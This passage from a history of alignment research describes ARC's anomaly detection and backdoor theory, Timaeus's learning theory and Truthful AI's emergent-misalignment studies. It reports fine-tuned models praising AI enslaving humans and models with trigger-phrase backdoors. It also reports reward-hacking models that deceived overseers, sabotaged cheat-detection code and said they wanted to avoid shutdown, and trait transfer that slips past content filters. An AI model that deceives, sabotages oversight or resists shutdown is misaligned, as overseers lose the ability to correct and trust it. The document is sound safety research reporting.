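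Christiano set out this idea, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. On an ordinary day, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because it forecasts that the diamond will be in the vault. If it forecasts the same picture because somebody will tamper with the camera, the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, and the detector should raise an alarm.

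The same method might catch a scheming model at the moment it stops behaving well, as ARC's Mark Xu discussed on the AXRP podcast in 2023. The detector would need an explanation that a computer can check, but no person would have to understand it. This is the main difference from most interpretability research, and it meant ARC had to define such an explanation.

### Best guesses from arguments

Few people expect to prove much about a large neural network, though a formal proof would be ideal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed a looser standard that mathematicians already use informally. For example, most mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, although nobody has proved it. One reason is a short calculation. A random number up to N is prime with probability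 of about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability of about 1/(ln N)². This gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases.

The calculation can go wrong. It gives the same estimate for prime pairs x and x + 1 as for twin primes, x and x + 2, until someone points out that either x or x + 1 is always even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*. Each step is ordinary deduction, except that the reasoner treats two things as unrelated until someone shows how they are related.

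ARC wanted a program that could take any precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and return a best guess of X's value. It called this program a *heuristic estimator* and wrote its output as Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

| | Takes in | Returns | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A statement and a proposed proof | True, false or no verdict | Nothing, once it has a valid proof |
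| Random sampling | A quantity and some random cases | An average with a margin of error | More cases |
| Heuristic estimator | A quantity and any number of arguments, or none | A best guess | A relevant new argument |

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that sampling is usually more trustworthy than a heuristic argument. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time. But the tests don't show why, and they would work just as well on a deliberately scrambled circuit. ARC needed the reason, because an anomaly detector has to check whether that reason still holds. Sampling is also impractical for very small probabilities, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

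Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, a good estimator's estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. Its estimates should also be consistent with any proofs it is given, and irrelevant arguments should not change them.

They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is impossible. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone could deliberately make the estimate worse using only valid arguments, so it matters where the arguments come from.

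### From a coin flip to a network

Let x be a fair random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average is 1/2. An estimator that knows nothing about how two factors are related will multiply their averages, so for x times x it guesses 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In fact x times x is just x, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, and its average is 1/2. The missing 1/4 is the *covariance*, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

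average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The presumption of independence means treating the covariance as zero until an argument justifies a better value. Here, the argument is that both factors are the same bit.

Each neuron in a neural network adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Mean propagation* estimates each neuron's average output layer by layer, without running the network on any input. This is exact for the weighted sums. If m is the list of averages from one layer, W the weights and b the constants the network adds, the averages of the next layer's sums are Wm + b. The average after the zero rule also depends on how the values are spread, so the estimator has to make an assumption about the spread, usually that the values follow a bell curve.

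*Covariance propagation* also tracks how neurons vary together. A weighted sum with weights W turns the table of input covariances, Σ, into WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.

Suppose two neurons receive the same bell-curve input, with average 0 and variance 1, and both replace negative values with zero. Each output then has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A third neuron subtracts one output from the other, so its result is always zero. An estimator that treats the two outputs as independent gives the difference a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. Modeling the difference as a bell curve then gives it about an 11% chance of exceeding 1. Including the covariance, which is also about 0.34, gives the correct variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.

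A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs, which is a reason to track only the covariances that seem to matter. But Christiano and colleagues showed that setting the rest to zero can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. For example, suppose five quantities each have variance 1 and each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9. If all the other covariances are set to zero, the sum of the first, third and fifth quantities minus the other two has a variance of 5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2. A better guess is that the covariance shrinks with distance, to 0.81 for quantities two places apart, 0.73 for three and so on, which gives a variance of about 1.06. This method works when the tracked pairs form a simple chain or tree, but the researchers did not know how to extend it to an arbitrary selection of pairs.

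Tracking pairs of variables is not always enough either. Let x and y be independent random bits, and let z be 1 exactly when they differ. Every pair has a covariance of zero, yet any two of the bits determine the third. ARC's more general method, cumulant propagation, can track relationships among three or more quantities. But it can also estimate a probability as below 0 or above 1, so its inventors considered it inadequate.

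### Surprise and coincidence

ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose a circuit with ten inputs outputs 1 for all 1,024 combinations. To someone who doesn't know why, this is as surprising as 1,024 coins all landing heads, or 1,024 bits of surprise. Checking every combination proves the pattern but doesn't make it less surprising, because each check comes out right for no apparent reason. If someone can point out in 20 bits that the last gate outputs 1 whenever a certain value is either 0 or 1, which it always is, the total falls from 1,024 bits to 20.

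ARC later named this *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once you accept it

The 2022 paper included a rough version that counted every step of an explanation as surprising, but described it as too crude. With a good measure, a computer could search for explanations that reduce the total surprise, much as gradient descent searches for weights that reduce a model's error. ARC hoped to train an explanation alongside the model in this way, with modest extra computation.

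The search can succeed only if suitable heuristic arguments exist. ARC's *no-coincidence principle* holds that every mathematical expression can be "adequately 'explained'" by one, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) puts it. The same paper also proposed that estimators should not be able to predict their own errors. For example, if an estimator can predict that its estimates for some kind of circuit are usually too low, those estimates should have been higher.

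In 2025 ARC turned the no-coincidence principle into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. If a circuit turns 30-bit strings into other 30-bit strings, about a million of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, about 1,024 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. If none did, that would be a coincidence with a chance of less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

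ARC conjectured that one fast program can check explanations for all such coincidences, in circuits of any size. The program should accept every circuit that has the property when given the right advice, which must be reasonably short, and reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. It may therefore wrongly accept some circuits. Ruling out such mistakes would require a short proof for every circuit that has the property, and complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

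The evidence for the general principle is suggestive. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal test for whether an argument is convincing.

David Matolcsi, a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, was troubled by an apparent exception to ARC's principle, the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. If ARC's principle is right, either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for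 it to be true. That is possible, but it is uncomfortable for a safety plan to depend on it.

### A new director and the search for rare outputs

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Jacob Hilton took over running ARC. The research plan was largely unwritten and known mainly to Christiano and Xu. Matolcsi had volunteered to write a public account of it soon after he arrived, but he kept putting this off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to them. He thought this was a large part of why ARC had published so little about its plans.

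Under Hilton, ARC tested its ideas on small language models. Ordinary testing gives little information about very rare failures, as Redwood had found in its injury project. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether other methods could do better.

The researchers used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they asked how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities of these target tokens, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once by chance.

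*Importance sampling* draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives the target output only after a certain word, which occurs in one in a million inputs. If researchers make that word appear in half the inputs, they see the output in about 500 of 1,000 runs. Each of those 500 counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the average over all 1,000 runs is about one in a million, the correct probability.

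*Activation extrapolation* uses the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach values that produce the target. It does not have to find an input that does so. The more sophisticated of the two versions splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that they are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

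| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | Makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately | Better of the two searches on smaller models |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | Changes one token at a time, and can find helpful combinations | Better of the two searches on larger models |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splits and recombines activations | Behind both searches |
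| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score | Barely better than guessing the same number every time |

The method closest to ARC's theory therefore performed worse than a direct search for bad inputs. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop it, for two good reasons. First, a search fails when the bad input is too hard to find. Nobody can feasibly find an input to the hash function SHA-256, a standard scrambling program, that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function's output as random. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which Redwood had already tried, whereas activation extrapolation might offer something new.

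Later work found weaknesses in both approaches. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns an estimate of zero. Splitting activations tends to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, as in the example of the three bits.

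The test was also much easier than the problem ARC cares about. Unlike in real text, every token in an input was independent of the others. The target was a single token, which a developer could block, whereas a catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions. To catch a scheming model, researchers would need a distribution of inputs that gave some probability, however small, to anything the model might meet after release, and would then estimate how often the model did something catastrophic.

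ARC studied a more abstract version of the same danger in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on a particular input. In the paper, an attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen input, and a defender must say whether a given input triggers one. The paper proves that the defender can succeed efficiently for any class of programs that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the program. The second result is only a limited warning for anomaly detection, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling and a developer can examine the training process as well as the finished model.

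### Matolcsi's objections

In 2025, after leaving ARC, Matolcsi published three essays on the obstacles he saw in its plans. He gave the full plan roughly no chance of working. His former colleagues usually put the chance at 10–20%, which would be plenty to justify the effort. He thought ARC might still discover a useful technique along the way, and he credited it with having a plan, which he thought most interpretability researchers lacked.

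Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model simply learns from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training text. Nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation of the model has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it offers no protection against scheming. Matolcsi didn't see how to allow the first kind of brute fact while ruling out the second.

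Letting the search decide what to explain seemed no better to him. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A search that rewards deep explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model responsible for deceiving people. One commenter suggested that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since gradient descent somehow determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives. The sceptical reply was that training only has to make the model perform well, whereas the search for explanations would also have to uncover scheming reliably, even where doing so did not help explain the model's performance.

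Explanations that appeal to goals raise another difficulty. People expect food in the shops because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, and it is hard to explain a world full of people without such reasoning. For the vault, the equivalent explanation is that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, which is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

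Both applications had problems. An anomaly detector may raise too many false alarms. If the power fails and the vault switches to a battery, the diamond is safe for a slightly new reason, and a detector that flags every new reason is useless. For rare outputs, the estimator's error may be much larger than the probability it is estimating. If a model would start a coup in one case in 10⁴⁰ under some very wide distribution of inputs, an estimate that is off by one in a billion cannot reveal it.

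A researcher still at ARC replied that the essays described the plan and its problems well. He thought the best argument for the work was that it might achieve a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would require a way to handle brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher largely agreed, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. At the time, ARC was concentrating on networks that perform small, exactly defined tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, where in principle everything has an explanation. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed if one method could explain several such networks.

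Christiano, by then back at ARC, gave a fuller answer in 2026. He conceded that ARC had been unclear on these questions a year earlier. It had expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts that need no explanation. He agreed that this was alarming, because a model's honesty might then be treated the same way. ARC now aimed to explain everything inside a computation and to accept brute facts only about the data from outside it.

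He also thought that ARC no longer had to decide what deserves an explanation. The new plan gives the estimator a computing budget as well as an argument. For a network with random weights, the estimator should need no argument. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes a single argument of about the same size will be enough to answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would handle unimportant details by computing for longer, so they would not take up space in the argument.

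Christiano wanted the simplest brute facts from which the model's behaviour could be derived. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, for example, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that favours simple facts should therefore not accept that claim without a reason.

This seems an improvement on the position that Matolcsi criticised, because it replaces a judgement about what needs explaining with a rule. Christiano acknowledged that it also makes the plan more ambitious. ARC had not yet tested the part about real data. Christiano said less about false alarms, but he thought ARC would now find out sooner whether it was wrong, because it had committed itself to explaining networks' behaviour at least as accurately as sampling could measure it. ARC calls this standard the matching sampling principle.

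## 2023–2026: Timaeus, Truthful AI and the study of how training shapes behaviour

ARC's two imagined reporters fitted the training data equally well, and so did the two ways of sorting Aligned AI's pictures. ARC hoped to build explanations of a model while training it. Two other nonprofits, Timaeus and Truthful AI, asked the more basic question of why training produces one kind of behaviour when another would fit the data just as well.

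Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argued that alignment depends on understanding how training shapes behaviour. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. Ordinary tests may not reveal the difference. Developers already try to shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, mostly without a theory of which data lead to which behaviour. Timaeus set out to develop such a theory, while Truthful AI trained models on unusual data and observed how they behaved.

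### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus in October 2023. Hoogland and van Wingerden had studied theoretical physics, and Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London. Their research programme came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In its launch announcement, Timaeus said it wanted to use ideas from mathematics and the sciences to make fundamental breakthroughs in alignment. It began with *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students had developed over about twenty years.

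A neural network's parameters can change without changing what the network does, contrary to an assumption in much of classical statistics. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights that feed into a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the output exactly the same. Some solutions have many more directions than others in which the parameters can move without affecting the output. The *local learning coefficient*, written λ, is lower for solutions with more of these directions, so it serves as a measure of a solution's effective complexity.

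Murfet gave a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with AXRP host Filan (2024). Suppose a model has ten weights, and near its best setting the loss (its average error) rises as the sum of the squares of all ten. Then λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the weights affect the loss there, λ is 4.

More generally, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Halving ε leaves 1/32 of the volume when λ is 5, and 1/16 when λ is 4. A solution with a low λ therefore accounts for more of the volume of low-loss settings.

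This matters to a Bayesian learner, which starts with some belief in every possible setting of the weights and updates those beliefs as it sees examples. Watanabe showed that with enough data, such a learner concentrates on the region where the following quantity is lowest:

nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss per example and log is the natural logarithm. The exact formula also has smaller terms. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n, so more data favours more accurate solutions even if they are more complex.

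Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 50 higher, roughly as if it required fixing the values of a hundred more weights.

| Examples (n) | A's extra penalty for inaccuracy (0.001n) | B's extra penalty for complexity (50 log n) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | A |
| About 670,000 | About 670 | About 670 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | B |

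The change, which researchers call a phase transition, is sudden because the learner's odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two totals. Without the smaller terms, the odds go from about 100 to 1 in favour of A some 5,000 examples before the crossover to about 100 to 1 in favour of B some 5,000 examples after it.

If two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and the one with the lower λ is preferred, whatever the amount of data. In ELK, the honest and dishonest reporters have the same loss. The preference for lower λ isn't reassuring by itself, since ARC feared that the dishonest reporter would be the simpler one for a large enough predictor. But researchers can at least try to measure λ.

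### Following λ through training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ repeatedly while training a language model with about three million weights. Each time, they randomly varied the weights near their current values and measured how much the loss rose. A small rise suggests that the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss, and so that λ is low.

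They then divided the training wherever λ briefly levelled off, and compared these stages with separate measurements of what the model had learned:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, and the use of a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction mechanism |
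| 8,500–17,000 | The second half, which lets it continue repeated patterns |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

Murfet told Filan that reading these stages off the loss curve alone would have felt like reading tea leaves. The match is good evidence that λ tracks real changes inside the network, but not that it causes them. Hoogland and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and had no full explanation for the third stage, when λ fell even though, in the standard account, a learner moves to more complex solutions as it sees more data.

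The same researchers trained a smaller model to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This result is the more interesting one for alignment, because a developer watching only the ordinary loss would have seen steady progress. The estimate of λ fell sharply over the same period, but one small model is not enough evidence to treat a falling λ as a warning sign.

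When Timaeus launched, it admitted that nobody knew how much of a network's structure forms in distinct stages. Four months later, it now expected that enough of the important structure forms this way for the approach to be viable, though it did not predict that all structure does.

Later experiments examined more directly why a network learns one solution rather than another. In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus described models that could either learn a general method or memorise the particular tasks in their training data. Models trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many kept the general method. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. This fits the trade-off in Watanabe's formula, since memorising more tasks requires a higher λ.

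*Patterning* (2026) took up the reverse problem of finding data that would produce a desired structure. The researchers could speed up or delay the formation of a mechanism in a small language model by giving some training examples more weight than others. In another test, two algorithms fitted the training data equally well, and the researchers used λ to steer the model towards one of them. If this worked in large models, it would be a way to align them as well as study them.

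### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights in small steps to reduce the loss, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting. Gradient descent may never reach the region a Bayesian learner would prefer. When Timaeus launched, a reader asked whether sudden drops in the loss of real networks were related to the transitions in the theory. The reply was that the link was not obvious and nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in anything larger than a toy network.

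Murfet agreed in his interview with Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification, but he treated it as a prediction to test by experiment. In 2023 he and several colleagues had found that in very small networks both kinds of learning jump between solutions, and that λ changes abruptly when they do.

Mathematicians have since narrowed the gap. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses a form of gradient descent with added random noise. The noise pulls the weights from solutions with fewer free directions towards those with more, and the pull becomes extremely strong near the latter. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites an earlier derivation of ordinary gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. Neither result proves that large language model training follows Watanabe's formula, but the objection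 no longer looks like a good reason to dismiss the theory.

Even a critic of singular learning theory, the alignment researcher Joar Skalse, wrote in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. He objected instead that a behaviour with a low λ need not be simple in the ordinary sense. As an example, he described a polynomial-fitting learner built so that a more complicated curve would have a lower λ than a simpler one. Murfet doubted the details of the example but accepted that such cases exist. He replied that λ measures how hard a behaviour is to represent in a particular model, and was never meant as a universal measure of simplicity. That seems right, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting the results of training without experiments. Researchers cannot conclude that training will favour honesty because it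 is simpler than deception without measuring λ for the network in question.

Dmitry Vaintrob raised a more practical difficulty in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formula becomes exact only as the data grows without limit, and its errors could be enormous for a large network with finite data. In the example above, B's advantage at a million examples is about 309, so an error in that difference only slightly larger than 309 could reverse the prediction. This worries me more than the Bayesian objection because it applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner.

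### Truthful AI and emergent misalignment

Owain Evans moved from FHI in Oxford to Berkeley in 2022 and founded Truthful AI there. The foundation Good Ventures, which lists a $1.65 million grant for the group, described its purpose as testing whether AI models have dangerous capabilities, though the group's best-known discovery was on a different subject.

The researchers had been studying whether a model can describe habits it acquired in training. They found that one of their models, which had learned to write insecure code, had also changed in ways unrelated to code. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Evans and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025.

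The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of data. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The researchers removed examples that openly discussed security or had suspicious names in the code.

The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. Another AI model judged about a fifth of its answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders, and recommendations to take dangerous doses of medicine.

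| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nothing further | None |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | The same insecure code, requested for a class on security | Almost none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba | Insecure code | About 5% |
| GPT-4.1, tested later | Insecure code | About 50% |

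The class on security is the most informative control because the code was identical and only the stated reason for wanting it changed. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the answers, perhaps that it is the kind of assistant that harms its users. The narrower lesson, "put security flaws in code", would have fitted the data equally well.

The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests far more often, yet it gave more misaligned answers to innocent questions, so fine-tuning had not simply removed GPT-4o's safety training.

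In a further experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers to requests containing the phrase, but hardly ever without the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have found almost nothing wrong. The model is a working example of the backdoors that ARC had studied in theory.

The results need careful interpretation because the misaligned answers were often cartoonish, and the same model gave acceptable answers most of the time. It gave misaligned answers less often on a broader set of questions. Praising tyrants in conversation doesn't show that a model would pursue any goal of its own. No developer would deliberately train an assistant only on thousands of flawed answers.

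### What explains it?

Other groups soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Training on insecure code had made smaller models less coherent, so the new datasets were better for experiments.

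OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, the tool Conjecture had helped develop. They found components that corresponded to immoral characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening one of them made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This gives some support to janus's idea that a language model can take on many characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment.

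Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why the model learned the general lesson. They found that a model could learn to give bad medical advice and remain normal otherwise only if training also penalised changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the general solution. That solution achieved a lower loss for a change of the same size, and random disturbances to the weights degraded it less.

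Stability under disturbance is close to what λ measures, so the two lines of research may meet here. This is the sort of explanation that Timaeus was founded to look for, but it does not confirm singular learning theory, because the general solution also fitted the data better for its size and the researchers were not testing Watanabe's formula.

### From insecure code to ordinary training

Emergent misalignment matters much more if it can arise from data that developers might use. In August 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues at Truthful AI trained models on examples of harmless reward hacking, such as stuffing a poem with the keywords that a careless grader looks for. The models then cheated on other tasks, and some also said they wanted to avoid being shut down. Evans summarises the finding as a spread from hacking harmless tasks to misaligned behaviour.

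That November, Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to its own training. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive its overseers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The documents had made the cheats easier to find, but developers do encounter this kind of cheating in practice.

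Anthropic then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, works on the same principle as the security class in Truthful AI's experiment, where the context made the act acceptable, so it no longer implied bad character. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude. Because the method doesn't reduce the cheating itself, a developer would still want to fix the tasks.

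Training data can also change a model's behaviour when nothing in the data looks wrong. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, including Evans, instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers written by a misaligned model passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed figures with sinister associations, such as 666.

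The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had started from different weights, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of the explanation. If two models start from the same weights, training the second for one small step to imitate the first, on any inputs, cannot move it further from the first and will usually move it closer. Developers often train models on the output of other models, and a filter that checks only the content of that output would miss the effect.

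### Two ways of working

Truthful AI got results much faster than Timaeus. A fine-tuning experiment can be done in weeks, and other groups reproduced and partly explained emergent misalignment within four months of its publication. Timaeus spent most of its first year checking whether its theory applied to small networks at all. In early 2025, Timaeus wrote that it could now estimate λ in models with billions of weights and had only recently been able to work directly on safety.

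Truthful AI's researchers came across emergent misalignment while looking for something else, and experts surveyed before publication had not foreseen it. The drawback of this approach is that developers learn about one more danger from each discovery but gain no general way to find the next. Timaeus hopes to provide such a method. The best test of its theory would be to predict a surprising failure in a large model before somebody finds it by experiment, which Timaeus has not yet publicly done.

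Frontier developers have readily taken up Truthful AI's work. OpenAI and Anthropic both published follow-up studies, and some researchers at Google DeepMind worked on the explanation with Soligo and Turner. Arb Research lists inoculation prompting as a method that most of the industry funds. Evans says several of his former mentees, including Cloud and Le, are now at Anthropic. Developers have taken up the work partly because they can repeat the experiments with tools they already have.

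Timaeus's clearest partnership is with the British government's AI Security Institute. Timaeus said in 2025 that the two were studying whether λ can distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that has learned the skill, and how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easy they are to steal. No frontier developer is publicly known to use λ in training the models it releases.

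Both groups were still nonprofits in 2026. Timaeus began as a fiscally sponsored project with a grant of $142,000. By February 2025 it had eight staff, planned to grow to as many as twelve, and had about $2.5 million for the year. In January 2026 it was hiring more engineers and scientists to work remotely.

Truthful AI is a small group around Owain Evans, and its papers depend heavily on visiting fellows and outside collaborators. It works from Constellation, the Berkeley office that Redwood set up, according to a profile of Evans by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Its paper on emergent misalignment appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, which is unusual recognition for an alignment nonprofit.

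## 2024–2026: Transluce and Goodfire, a nonprofit and a company that look inside models

Truthful AI found emergent misalignment by questioning its models, but questioning would not reveal misalignment in a model that answers normally. Two organisations founded in 2024 build tools for examining a model's internal computation as well as its answers. Transluce is a charity that wants the public to be able to check AI systems. Goodfire is a company that has raised more than $200 million to help developers understand and change their systems. Their methods overlap considerably, and in November 2026 both agreed to work inside OpenAI, so comparing them can show what difference it makes to be a charity or a company.

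### Splitting activations into features

Researchers want to turn a model's activations, a very long list of numbers, into a short list of concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which Conjecture worked on in 2022, do this by finding patterns, called *features*, across many neurons. Researchers or another AI model then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and write a short description of it.

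Suppose a model has three neurons and the autoencoder has found four features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Children | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Danger | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activations of 3, 2 and 1 are two units of "medicine" plus one unit of "children". Subtracting the "children" pattern leaves 2, 2 and 0, which is "medicine" alone. A model that was about to give a child's dose might now give an adult's. Changing a feature to change a model's behaviour is called steering.

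Activations of 2, 2 and 2 are harder to interpret. They could be two units of "law", or one unit each of "medicine", "children" and "danger". The autoencoder is trained to use few features, so its output will be "law", which may be wrong. A real model has many thousands of neurons, so nobody can check each reading by hand.

Such problems had lowered expectations by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

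The most discouraging evidence came from Google DeepMind's report *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. Lewis Smith and colleagues compared autoencoder features with a much simpler tool, a *linear probe*, for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless requests and find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe then measures how far a new request's activations lie in that direction. The probe did better than the features, especially on requests unlike those in the training data, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

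However, a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so features can still help when researchers don't know what to look for. OpenAI, for example, used features to find the immoral characters behind emergent misalignment.

### Transluce and the search for bad behaviour

Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, launched Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT. At the launch, Transluce argued that whether a model is safe to release "must be a matter of public conversation", and that the tools for judging safety should follow publicly agreed practices. It therefore planned to build its tools publicly. Transluce asks for donations, which it says help it attract senior technical staff and make longer-term bets.

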